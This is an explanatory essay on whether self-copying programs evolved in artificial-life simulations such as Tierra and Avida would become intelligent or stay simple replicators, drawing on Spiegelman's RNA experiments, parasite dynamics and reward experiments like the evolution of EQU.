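# Would Artificial Life Evolved in Simulation Become Intelligent, or Only Good at Surviving?

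## What the question asks and the argument for the simple outcome

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes built in software, machines or chemistry. Much of the field works with populations of small computer programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for memory and processor time, so they evolve over many generations. The idea is about as old as the computer. Taylor, Dorin and Korb trace it to John von Neumann's theoretical work and Nils Aall Barricelli's early experiments, and they say that artificial intelligence and artificial life were both goals from the start.

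Some people still expect such programs to evolve minds like ours if they have enough time and a rich enough world. Others expect them to settle into copying themselves and grabbing resources, because selection favors survival, and thinking is only one way to survive, usually one that uses a lot of resources. Here, "minds like ours" means human-level intelligence, the ability to learn and to solve about as wide a range of unfamiliar problems as people can, including by planning and by building on what others have learned. Whether such a program would also be conscious is a separate question.

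### A population of programs

A simple simulation might have a computer memory with room for 1,000 programs. Each program is 110 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself, one instruction at a time. When the memory overflows, the system deletes programs at random. Copying occasionally goes wrong. Most errors ruin the copy, but one removes ten instructions the program doesn't need. This mutant has only 100 instructions to copy, so it makes eleven copies in the time the others take to make ten.

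That ratio is the mutant's fitness relative to its rivals. If *p* is the mutant's share of the memory, its share after one more round of copying and deleting is, on average,

*p′* = 1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + 1 − *p*).

In other words, the odds of mutant to ancestor grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. They start at 1 to 999. After 50 rounds the mutant holds about a tenth of the memory, after 73 rounds half, and after 121 rounds 99 percent. (Luck matters at the beginning. A single mutant with a ten percent advantage dies out by accident roughly four times in five, and evolution then has to wait for the same error to turn up again.)

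Short programs spread even though nobody selects for them. They take less time to copy, so they fill the limited space faster than longer programs do. *Tierra*, the biologist Thomas Ray's short account of his well-known system of that name, lists the same ingredients: self-replicating entities, a finite environment and heritable variation. The only clearly defined standard of fitness in Ray's system is the ability to replicate.

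### Survival selection and task reward

Suppose another copying error produces a program of 132 instructions, and the 22 extra ones happen to add two numbers together. This program leaves five copies for every six the ancestor leaves, and it gradually disappears. Now suppose the experimenter rewards addition by doubling the processor time of any program that outputs a correct sum. The longer program then leaves ten copies for every six the ancestor leaves, and it takes over the memory.

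In the first case the adder faces survival selection, meaning that no goal is scored and variants spread only by living and reproducing in their world. In the second case it receives a task reward, an advantage in reproduction that the experimenter grants for solving a chosen problem. People often use evidence about one as if it were evidence about the other. The Foresight Institute's *Can "artificial life" evolve intelligence?* relays a *New Scientist* article headlined "Artificial life forms evolve basic intelligence". One of the researchers quoted there works with HyperNEAT, a method for evolving large neural networks, and says that the evolved brains have millions of connections and "still perform a task well". That is good evidence that mutation and selection can build a capable controller once somebody has picked the task, but weak evidence that one would appear if nobody had. Conversely,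 a survival-only run that yields nothing but tiny copiers is weak evidence about what evolution could build for a reward.

Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, argues that artificial selection, such as rewarding programs for tasks, "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the creatures cannot invent their own fitness functions. But Ray concedes that freely evolving programs do no useful work. Ray planned to let selection for survival produce complex creatures and then breed them for jobs, as people bred dogs and cabbages.

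Recent systems combine selection for survival with selection for solving problems. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) starts with random instructions, and self-copying programs arise from them without any fitness goal. It then adds a rule that makes a program's interactions depend on how well it solves problems. A lineage still needs its own evolved copying mechanism to persist, so the replication comes from survival selection and much of the problem-solving comes from the rule.

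The line between survival selection and task reward is blurry in places. A designer who hides the food at the end of a maze has also, in a way, chosen a problem. A workable test is where the advantage comes from. Under survival selection, however artificial the world, a behaviour is favoured for its effects in that world, such as reaching food or shaking off a parasite, whereas a task reward is a bonus given by a routine that checks an answer.

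### A ladder of abilities

The labels "intelligent" and "only good at surviving" are too coarse to sort real experiments. In *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues (2000) call flexible adaptive behaviour, the capacity to act appropriately in a complex and changing environment, the easiest aspect of mind to detect, and consciousness the hardest. They add that this flexibility comes in degrees, that most artificial life work already shows some of it, and that progress requires distinguishing the degrees clearly. The ladder below is one way to do so.

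| Rung | What the agent can do | Observation that places it there |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Make more of itself | It multiplies when it has memory and energy. Changing its other inputs makes no difference to what it does. |
| Fixed response | Follow an inherited rule from present input to action | A new input brings a new action. The same input brings the same action, whatever came before. |
| Memory | Carry earlier input forward in an internal state | Two clones receive the same input now but had different inputs a moment ago, and they act differently. The rule linking past to action stays the same for life. |
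| Lifetime learning | Change its behaviour through its own experience | It meets a pairing of signal and food that none of its ancestors met, and its choices improve over repeated trials. Its offspring start from scratch. |
| Planning with a model of the world | Work out consequences before acting | After it has explored, the experimenter blocks its usual route. It takes a good new route at the first attempt. |
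| Cumulative culture | Build on what others have learned | With genomes held fixed and individuals replaced one by one, the group's skill climbs past what any loner reaches in a lifetime. |
| Human-level intelligence | Learn and solve about as wide a range of unfamiliar problems as people can | It handles many kinds of problem unlike anything in its lineage's past, about as well as people do. |

The distinction between memory and lifetime learning needs the most care. If the food has switched sides every few generations throughout a lineage's history, evolution can encode the rule "when the left side fails, try the right" in the genome. An agent with that rule appears to learn, but it only remembers its last failure and follows an inherited instruction. The test therefore has to use a pairing that the agent's ancestors never encountered.

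Every test in the table involves interfering with the agent and observing what changes. None relies only on whether the agent did something impressive, because some impressive feats, such as the following ones by bees and a slime mould, don't require a high rung. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) describes work by Vasas and Chittka on how bees solve numerical tasks. The bees fly past the targets in a particular pattern, which simplifies the visual input so much that an artificial network of four neurons can estimate the number. The paper also cites a slime mould that solved a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light.

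Evolution doesn't have to follow the ladder, either. *Cognition spaces* (2026) proposes dropping categorical definitions and mapping cognitive systems as points in a space, with large empty regions that reflect accidents of evolution, physical constraints and limits of design. That is probably more accurate. An animal might copy its neighbours' skills but plan badly, or live alone and plan well. The ladder just helps keep claims about different abilities separate.

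### The argument in five premises

Here is the case for the simple outcome, in about as strong a form as it will bear.

1. Selection keeps whatever leaves the most copies.
2. Simple replicators are usually cheaper to run, and easier for evolution to find, than complex ones.
3. Where behaviour matters at all, a fixed response usually suffices, and cognition costs something.
4. Nothing in a simulated world keeps raising the demand on the agents that live there.
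5. Human intelligence was a rare outcome of evolution on Earth, so it does not show what to expect elsewhere.

Therefore evolved agents will copy themselves, seek resources and do little more.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and by itself it supports neither side. If organisms with minds leave more copies than organisms with only reflexes, selection keeps the minds. Ray writes that evolution "never escapes from its ultimate imperative: self-replication", but adds that the means it finds can become so convoluted that the underlying drive starts to look superfluous.

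Premises 2 and 3 are the empirical ones. Ray hoped for the opposite outcome, but he states premise 2 flatly: on a single computer, a tiny algorithm that copies itself fast cannot lose to a larger one that takes longer, and there is "no need to do anything more complicated than copy yourself quickly". For premise 3, *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes a system in which programs use a single energy budget to execute code, interact and replicate, so each step spent computing leaves less energy for copying. It also points out that standard evolutionary game theory treats replication as an update applied from outside. In such models, computing takes nothing away from an agent's replication, so the half of premise 3 that says thinking uses up resources is false by construction.

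But both premises explain only why a short program beats a long one while the memory holds little else. The argument needs premise 4 to show that this result lasts, and that premise looks like its weakest part. Once short copiers fill the memory, they become the main part of every program's environment. In a population of programs that play a repeated game of known length and cooperate for as long as their partners do, a mutant that betrays its partner in the last round will spread. The best mutant is then one that betrays in the second-to-last round, and so on. Each invasion changes which strategy works best, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Ray makes the point with tropical forests on white sand, where an immense number of species live on sand, air, water and sunlight but have adapted mostly to one another.

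But a defender of premise 4 can also use the game in reply. In theory, betrayal spreads to earlier and earlier rounds until it reaches the first, and then there is nothing left to discover. The demand rises for a while and then stops rising. Premise 4 is only that nothing *keeps* raising it. Experiments can check whether that is true of the simulations people have built, but it would be far harder to defend as a claim about every simulation anybody could build.

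Premise 5 is needed to meet an objection to the other four. Blind evolution produced human-level intelligence once, so it could do so again in a computer, which is roughly how the philosopher David Chalmers argues. The usual reply is that hardly any species have evolved such intelligence. PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?* quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who estimated in 1995 that as many as 50 billion species may have existed since the origin of life and that one of them achieved the kind of intelligence needed to establish a civilisation.

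The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list. The words "and do little more" follow only if survival drives and intelligence are alternatives, so that a lineage that gets good at one forgoes the other. A hungry rat learning a maze gives reason to doubt this, since it learns in order to satisfy its hunger. The abstract of Pontes (2021), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Cognition*, describes cognition as a control system with values at its core, and on that view intelligence could hardly be separated from survival drives. Steven Pinker's remark that "Becoming smart is just one option", which getAbstract quotes in its summary of *How the Mind Works*, supports the claim that intelligence is one of many ways for a lineage to survive. That claim is weaker than the assumption the simple outcome needs, because it does not imply that a lineage that becomes intelligent loses its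 survival drives.

### Who has expected what

The boldest forecasts date from the field's early years. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) recalls the excitement around the Santa Fe Institute conferences organised by Chris Langton, who coined the phrase "artificial life". It quotes a prediction from that period that a new class of organisms would probably emerge "within fifty to a hundred years". The paper finds that three decades later, researchers are asking similar questions but predicting less.

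Ray was among those who hoped that digital evolution would produce intelligence. The magazine of the California Academy of Sciences reported in 1994 that Ray wanted the digital equivalents of "pterodactyls, hummingbirds, pumas, and hominids". Ray put the price of a single machine complex enough for them at 300 million dollars, and so began recruiting thousands of volunteers with spare room on their computers. The 1995 report says that digital evolution could presumably reach levels of complexity that "could lead to sentient and eventually intelligent beings". These would be so alien that people might fail to recognise them ("forget the Turing test", Ray advises). An essay from the same year explains why in a section on digital "neural networks". A chemical message between nerve cells is either present or absent, while one computer process can send another a bit pattern of any length. Evolution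 in a computer would therefore be unlikely to reinvent the neuron, and might reach the same abilities with something simpler.

Ray gives several grounds for optimism, some better than others. Computers are fast, and carbon chemistry produced the human mind despite being what Ray calls "a lousy medium for information processing". Both points bear on how quickly evolution might build a mind if selection favoured one, but not on whether selection would. The Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal diversity that Ray dates to about 600 million years ago, is a more interesting ground. Life had stayed single-celled for nearly three billion years before it, and Ray admits that if complexity had instead increased steadily over all that time, waiting for it in a computer would probably be hopeless. Ray's optimism therefore depends on such explosions being a general property of evolving systems once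 conditions are right, and Earth provides one example. Ray's answer to premise 4 was the volunteer network, where the available processor time would change as people used their machines, and programs would have to sense the changes and move.

Ray also co-wrote *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, a list of fourteen challenges that Bedau and colleagues drew up after a conference. The eleventh is to demonstrate "the emergence of intelligence and mind in an artificial living system". In explaining the twelfth, they note that many people think it "only a matter of time" before artificial life creates machines that are alive, intelligent and able to set their own goals. But while they saw a chance of significant progress within a decade on at least the first ten problems, they described the last four, including the one on mind, as more speculative. The sixth problem is to determine what is inevitable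 in open-ended evolution, and whether digital systems have the same potential for innovation as physical ones. They report that many researchers believed the digital life of the day fell far short.

The evidence is thinner than these ambitions would suggest, partly because for a long time few researchers in the field looked for intelligence. *Artificial Life and Natural Intelligence* (Downing, 2004) explains that high-level intelligence was traditionally unpopular in artificial life research. The topic raised difficult philosophical questions, hype had embarrassed the field of artificial intelligence, and the idea of a brain that controls everything centrally conflicted with the community's commitment to order that emerges from simple parts. Because so few experiments aimed to evolve a mind, the absence of evolved minds is weaker evidence that simulated evolution can't produce them.

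Sceptics in online debates argue that evolution selects only for the genome's persistence, and that whatever design achieves it, intelligent or not, is incidental. They grant that intelligence is useful to species that face very varied surroundings, but it also takes a lot of energy, and in a narrow environment the generalist tends to lose to the specialist. Hossaini reaches a similar view from biology and finds it alarming. Evolution produced robust agency in bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before it produced cognition, so machines that seek energy and reproduce could become an invasive nuisance while remaining quite stupid. This is still a conjecture, and Hossaini offers no example of such a machine.

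### Three readings of the conclusion

Much of this disagreement shrinks once one asks which agents the conclusion is about.

The question may be about the typical agent. A program picked at random from a world that has been evolving for a long time will probably be a simple copier. Premises 1 to 3 support this conclusion well, and so does Mayr's count, since almost no lineage on Earth has produced a civilisation. Someone who believes that minds would evolve can accept all of this, because a few agents could still be intelligent. Even one sceptical picture, in which most living planets are covered in green slime, has intelligence arising by luck on a very few of them.

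The question may instead be about the most capable agent that ever appears in a run. Ray denies that evolution has any general trend toward complexity, and points to gut parasites that have lost their digestive systems and cave animals that have lost the use of their eyes. Ray also notes that the first organisms were extremely simple, so a lineage that becomes more complex can set a new record, while one that becomes simpler again only rejoins the many simple organisms. The maximum can therefore keep rising while the average barely changes. To test this reading, an experimenter has to track the highest capability that any agent reaches, rather than the population average, and see whether it levels off.

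The strongest reading is that nothing above some rung can evolve in software. A single successful run would refute this, but no number of failed runs could prove it, because each might have been too short or too small. Ray's case against it starts from the fact that instruction sets like Tierra's are capable of universal computation. Ray takes this to suggest that evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity". But universal computation only means that a program for an intelligent agent exists somewhere among the possible sequences of instructions. Evolution can reach that program only through a chain of ancestors that each survived and reproduced, and Ray describes the sequences that can live at all as thin tendrils and sheets in an otherwise empty space.

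## Why short, fast copiers often win

A famous case of evolution towards simplicity happened in a test tube. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois took the genome of a virus and supplied everything needed to copy it. After 74 rounds of copying, the genome had lost most of its length.

The virus, Qβ, infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome is a strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) 4,217 bases long, with three genes that the virus needs outside the laboratory. *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation* describes what they do: one makes a protein that attaches the virus to a bacterium and later bursts the bacterium open, another makes the coat, and the third makes the main part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA.

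In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put this RNA into a solution of purified replicase and the four building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube of the same mixture, and they repeated this until they had made 74 transfers. Along the way they cut the interval to five minutes, so that RNA which finished copying early was most likely to be in the next sample. They wanted to know what would happen to RNA molecules if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible.

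The RNA in the tube didn't have to infect a bacterium, build a coat or provide its own replicase, because the experimenters supplied the replicase and moved the RNA to fresh tubes. Its three genes were no longer needed, but copying them still took time. After the fourth transfer the RNA no longer produced infectious virus, and by the 74th it had lost 83 percent of its length. It still had to keep the sequence that the replicase recognises, since the replicase doesn't copy random fragments of the genome. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three genes but kept this recognition sequence.

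The shortened RNA multiplied about 15 times as fast as the original, and its length explains only part of that. A molecule with 17 percent of the bases should take about a sixth of the time to copy, which gives a factor of six. The total amount of RNA in the tube also grew 2.6 times as fast, and multiplying the two factors gives about 15. Mills and colleagues concluded that the variant had probably also become better at interacting with the enzyme.

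(Popular accounts usually have the RNA shrinking from about 4,500 bases to 218, and *Viruses and Evolution*, a journal article, repeats the second figure. The laboratory's own numbers were different. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, give the 74-transfer variant 550 bases out of an original 3,600, which was their figure for the whole genome at the time.)

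The experiment supports premise 1, that selection keeps whatever leaves the most copies. Which replicator leaves the most copies depends on the environment. The short RNA outcompetes the virus in a tube stocked with replicase, but it would leave no copies in a dish of healthy bacteria.

This experiment is weaker support than its fame suggests for premise 2, that simple replicators take fewer resources to run and are easier to find than complex ones. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA didn't copy itself. The replicase copied it, and nothing the RNA did could reduce the supply of replicase. The RNA also shrank in response to one particular selection pressure. When Levisohn and Spiegelman cut the supply of one of the four building blocks to a hundredth of its usual level, they obtained a variant that was no shorter than an earlier fast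 copier but doubled in 1.16 minutes under those conditions, against 1.81 minutes for the earlier one. They also selected a variant that doubled in half the usual time in the presence of a drug that hinders copying, but had no advantage without the drug. Once the useless bases were gone, the direction of evolution depended on what was scarce or poisonous in the tube.

### Copiers in a computer

Barricelli had run the first experiments with evolution inside a computer more than a decade earlier. In his simulations, whole numbers copied themselves along a row of memory cells and competed for places. He first published the work in Italian in 1954. Taylor (2026), in *Barricelli translation and commentary published with free access!*, announced that he and Giulia Bianchi had translated the paper into English and written a commentary on it, both for the journal *Artificial Life*.

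Unlike Barricelli's numbers, which multiplied by an external rule, the programs in Ray's Tierra carry their own copying instructions, so mutation can change how they copy. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats memory as space and processor time as energy. The memory, or "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions, and Ray starts a run with a single handwritten program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long.

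The ancestor first searches for two marker patterns, one at its beginning and one at its end, and subtracts their addresses to get its own length. It then requests a free memory block of that length and copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time. Finally it executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own processor, and the ancestor starts on the next copy. The first round takes 839 processor steps.

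Selection in Tierra is a fairly pure form of selection for survival. Tierra gives each program a short turn on the real processor. When the memory is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest, though programs that keep making errors are deleted sooner. Programs vary because bits flip at random, both in memory and during copying, and because instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result.

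When every program gets turns of the same length, the programs shrink. At a suitable mutation rate, they can reach their final size after as few as 300 million executed instructions. The shortest self-replicator that evolved has 22 instructions. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30, so evolution doesn't always find even the simplest solution. The 22-instruction program copies itself in 146 steps, which makes it 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. As with Spiegelman's RNA, being shorter accounts for only part of the gain (a factor of 3.6). The rest comes from taking fewer steps to copy each instruction.

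Ray even had to prohibit some kinds of simplicity. His *documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998) explains that the system sets a minimum size for offspring because some mutants otherwise produce large numbers of tiny ones. The system also requires a mother program to copy a minimum number of instructions before it divides, because mutants otherwise produce many empty blocks of memory.

### How much an advantage in length is worth

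Suppose that all programs get equal processor time and that copying time is proportional to length. While an 80-instruction program doubles its numbers once, a 22-instruction program doubles 80/22, or about 3.6, times. If deaths fall on both kinds alike, the ratio of short programs to long ones grows in each ancestral generation by a factor of

2^(80/22) / 2 ≈ 6.2.

The descendants of one short program among 999 ancestors would, on average, make up a fifth of the population after three generations, 60 percent after four and 90 percent after five. Using Ray's measured copying times instead of the lengths gives a factor of about 27 per generation.

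Ray's contests between programs of different sizes, with mutation switched off, match this calculation only roughly. A 79-instruction program drove a 93-instruction rival to extinction in about 6 million executed instructions. It never beat rivals of 80 or 81 instructions, and the two populations settled into a small stable cycle. But it eliminated an 89-instruction program in under a million executed instructions, because that program took about 40 percent more steps than normal to copy itself. Selection acts on the time per copy, which depends only partly on length.

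Time per copy also depends on how the system divides processor time among programs. According to Tierra's documentation, the experimenter can make the length of a program's turn depend on the program's length raised to a chosen power. If a program has *L* instructions and its turn is proportional to *L*^*p*, copying takes a time proportional to *L*^(1 − *p*).

| Power *p* | Length of a turn | Doublings of the 22-instruction program while the 80-instruction one doubles once | Effect on the ratio of short to long programs |
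|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal for all | 3.6 | Grows 6.2-fold |
| 0.5 | Square root of program length | 1.9 | Grows 1.9-fold |
| 1 | Proportional to program length | 1 | No change |
| 2 | Square of program length | 0.28 | Falls to 0.6 of its value |

The short program loses its advantage when processor time is proportional to program length, and the long program wins when processor time grows faster than length. The sample settings in Tierra's documentation use turns whose length doesn't depend on the program, so they favour short programs.

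*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) also reports results under the other settings. Under the neutral rule, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, in one case for 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. Under a rule that favoured large programs, sizes usually rose to a plateau in the upper hundreds, but in one run they passed 23,000. Ray gives only the sizes of these large programs and mentions no new ability that came with them, and a long program isn't necessarily a clever one.

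Long programs also end up with more errors in each copy because they have more instructions to copy, and longer turns don't fix this. Two of Ray's communities died out after their average genome had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray suspects that the genomes had "melted" from too many errors.

One creature seems to have exploited the rule for allocating processor time. Ray found it at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. Its copying loop moved three instructions in each pass where the ancestor's moved one, which reduced the overhead of looping, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. Ray counts this as an increase in complexity because the loop is more intricate than the ancestor's, although the whole program has only 36 instructions. The creature also doubled its share of processor time. Ray doesn't explain how, but the documentation lists what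 looks like the same creature under size 72, twice the length of its code. If the run allocated time in proportion to size, occupying twice the memory it needed would have doubled its share.

None of these resource rules is the natural one, since a bigger plant catches more light but a bigger virus mostly has more to copy. Tierra also has an option that imitates sunlight. Processor time falls on random spots in the soup, and a program there receives more of it if its code closely matches an arbitrary pattern, by default the word "chlorophill" (spelled that way because the system's alphabet stops at *v*). Avida, a later system, gives extra processor time to programs that perform computations. Each of these rules makes a different kind of program easy to sustain. Premise 2 is right about the burden of running extra code when that code takes time and brings in no resources. Many simulations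 work this way, but that is a design choice.

### How easily copying starts

The other half of premise 2 says that simple replicators are easier for evolution to find. Tierra can't test how the first copier arises, because Ray wrote it. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without one. Its soup held 131,072 (2^17) programs, each a random string of 64 bytes, in a language with ten instructions. In every round, or epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps and cuts it in half again. The instructions can write anywhere in the joined string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system has no fitness function, and it never adds or removes a program. A self-replicator is a program that tends to leave its own code in both halves.

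Stable self-replicators appeared in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The team detected them with a statistical measure that stays near zero for random bytes and jumps when many copies of the same code fill the soup. So the 40 percent includes only runs in which a self-replicator took over, and one that arose but was wiped out would not be counted.

Most copiers must have come from programs rewriting one another, not from the random strings present at the start. In runs of only 128 epochs, just 3 in 1,000 showed a takeover. When the team planted one working copier at the beginning, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 percent of runs. Together, these figures suggest that only about one run in seventy had a copier at or near the start. Mutation wasn't essential either, since about half the runs still produced a takeover with mutation off and a fixed sequence of pairings. In one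 run that the team traced byte by byte, the first copier appeared after more than 2,300 epochs.

Whether copiers take over depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte is enough to make a copier of sorts, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. No copier ever appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can in principle compute anything other languages can, but after billions of executions the soup was still almost perfectly random. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the team managed to write by hand took 60 bytes. They also designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no copier appeared in that either.

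A rough calculation suggests why a long copier is unlikely to arise by chance. One particular byte turns up once in 256 tries, and one particular string of 25 bytes about once in 10^60. Many different strings might work as copiers, which would improve the odds, but it would take a very large number of them to make one likely. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted a handwritten copier in either version of SUBLEQ, it often took over quickly, so copiers can spread in the language once one exists. The researchers think that the length of the shortest copier matters a great deal, but they don't expect it to be the whole explanation.

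In chemistry, replication also arises easily in some settings but not in others that look much like them. The Qβ replicase is known for producing small self-amplifying RNAs even when nobody has added any RNA for it to copy. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors* compares it with the replicase of a related virus, MS2. The Qβ enzyme made such RNAs within about ten minutes, whereas the MS2 enzyme made none in 75 minutes under the same conditions.

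When copiers arise, very crude ones can do well. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe two systems from 1990. In Walter Fontana's system, the programs were mathematical functions that took one another as input, and the whole population often converged on the function that returns its input unchanged. Applying one copy of this function to another produces a third. This replication is trivial, and some experimenters ban it. In the other system, Coreworld, a copier of two instructions often took over, while a more complex one that the researchers had planted eventually died of its own copying errors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw something similar in their own 2024 study when they ran the instruction set of an old Intel processor, the 8080, on one long strip of memory. The copiers there always consisted of two bytes, repeated. No copier with a loop ever replaced them, and the team suggests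 this may be because the two-byte kind worked so well.

But later copiers sometimes displace the first ones. On a grid of 16-byte programs for another old processor, the Z80, the early copiers wrote to their neighbours indirectly, through the processor's temporary storage area. Copiers that used the processor's dedicated instructions for moving blocks of memory usually displaced them later. In one version of Forth on a long strip of memory, the successful copiers had a long stretch of code that did nothing, followed by a short working part. Execution in that world starts at random places, and starting in the middle of the working part usually causes an error. The padding makes that less likely, although it also means fewer copies. The longer programs persisted without any reward for length, because the number of copies they left depended on avoiding errors as well as on speed.

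### Parasites

In Tierra, programs soon begin to use other programs as well as compete with them for memory and time. The ancestor has one pattern marking the start of its copying code and another marking the end of the whole program, and the two differ by a single bit. If that bit flips in the first pattern, the program identifies the start of the copying code as its own end. It then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a daughter that contains only those 45, without the copying code.

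This 45-instruction daughter cannot reproduce on its own. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against overwriting, so any program can run its neighbour's code. When the daughter calls for a copying routine, the system searches outwards for the matching pattern, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If an intact program lies within that range, its routine copies the daughter. Parasites like this typically emerge within the first few million instructions of a run.

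The parasite has less to copy than its host, so with equal turns it copies faster, and at first its numbers grow. Then hosts become scarce, most of the parasites' calls for copying code fail, and the resulting errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue. As they die, the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall like predators and prey in the standard equations of ecology. The parasite is simpler than its host and takes less computation to copy, in line with premise 2. Despite the arithmetic above, it can never replace the host, because it multiplies only where a more complete program lives nearby.

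Parasites also changed which hosts survived. Ray put together a community of twenty host sizes, switched mutation off and ran it for 30 million instructions. Only the eight smallest sizes survived. When Ray repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, fifteen of the twenty host sizes survived. Ray compares this to the effect of a keystone species, one whose presence keeps many others in a community, but doesn't work out the mechanism. This was a single comparison, and with mutation off the parasite could only preserve existing variety. Still, it reversed much of the advantage of being small without any change to how the system shared out processor time.

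Biochemists have since produced the same relationship in RNA. Spiegelman's 1967 experiment supplied ready-made replicase, so carrying the gene for it only slowed an RNA's copying. In the experiments that *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes, the tube instead contains the bacterial machinery for making proteins. An RNA can be copied only if it carries a working replicase gene or is near another RNA that does, which makes the gene worth its extra length. Shortened RNAs that have lost the gene still appear, and they are copied by the replicase that the complete ones provide. But when the researchers enclose the mixture in tiny droplets of water in oil, the complete RNAs persist alongside them. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* reports that a long run of this kind began with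 one sort of RNA and ended with a network of several.

Ray followed the effects of parasitism in Tierra through a run of about a billion instructions. Hosts of 79 instructions evolved that the 45-instruction parasite could not exploit, and later a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could. Biologists call this kind of contest an arms race. What Ray calls hyper-parasites then evolved and drove the parasites to extinction. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces the address and length stored there with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

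The population was now made up of close relatives, and programs evolved that could copy themselves only when similar programs lay next to them in memory, each passing control to its neighbour. Programs of 27 instructions invaded these groups by sitting between two neighbours and intercepting control as it passed. Ray had planned none of this, and every step was an adaptation to other programs. Copiers therefore do create new demands on one another, which counts against the expectation that a soup of short programs will stay as it is. But all of these adaptations were ways of getting copied. Even cooperation seems to have spread because it allowed programs to be shorter. The cooperative programs were 24 percent smaller than the ancestor.

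## How evolving programs come to compute more than copying requires

In 1992 the researcher Chris Adami changed Tierra to give extra processor time to any program that output the sum of two numbers it had read. *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke's chapter on the system that grew out of this work, reports that Adami got programs that performed some simple tasks.

This is the beginning of the best reply to premise 2. According to this reply, simple replicators usually need fewer resources to run and are easier for evolution to find, but selection still builds complex functions, provided that they bring in more resources than they use and that useful stepping stones lead to them. A stepping stone is an intermediate ability that persists because it is useful in itself and later becomes part of a more complex one.

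### How Avida rewards computation

Tierra was awkward for such experiments, so in 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a new platform, Avida. An Avida program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and it runs on its own simulated processor. It copies itself much as a Tierra program does, with occasional errors. The offspring takes a place in a world of fixed size, usually replacing the program that was there.

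In Avida, each program runs on its own simulated processor, and the processors run at different speeds. A program can speed up its processor by reading in numbers, computing with them and outputting the correct answer to a problem on the experimenter's list. The default list has nine logical operations, and each can speed up a program's processor only once.

The hardest of the nine is EQU (short for "equals"). It compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida has no instruction that does this. Its only logical instruction is *nand*, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five of these. One way is to use three of them to compute A OR B, a fourth to compute A NAND B, and the fifth to combine the two results:

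| A | B | A NAND B | A OR B | NAND of the two results (EQU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

NAND and OR are both rewarded operations. Logically, a program that already performs both needs only one more *nand* to compute EQU, though it also has to get the intermediate results into the right places.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used EQU to study how evolution produces a function that needs many instructions working together. In their experiment a program's fitness was

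*w* = *LR* / *T*,

where *L* is its length, *R* is the product of its rewards and *T* is the number of instructions it executes to make one offspring. The factor *L* removes most of the disadvantage of being long, much as Tierra's length-proportional setting does. Each function multiplies *R* by 2^*n*, where *n* is the smallest number of *nand* instructions that can produce it, so NOT is worth a factor of 2 and EQU a factor of 32.

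The ancestor needed 189 steps per offspring. A program that gained NOT would therefore reproduce faster even if the function added 188 steps, and one that gained EQU would do so even if it added 5,800. The shortest EQU program the team could write has 19 instructions. A program that performed all nine functions would run about 34 million (2^25) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. The burden of extra code is trivial compared with these rewards, so the experiment mostly tests the other half of premise 2, whether evolution can find a complex program at all.

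### Twenty-three populations in fifty

Each population began as 3,600 copies of a handwritten program that could copy itself but performed no logic operations. Thirty-five of its 50 instructions did nothing. The runs lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. They differed in what Avida rewarded.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
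|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row produced more variants than those where all nine functions were rewarded, with an average of 21.5 million different genomes against 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. Premise 2 predicts this for a world where the intermediate functions aren't rewarded.

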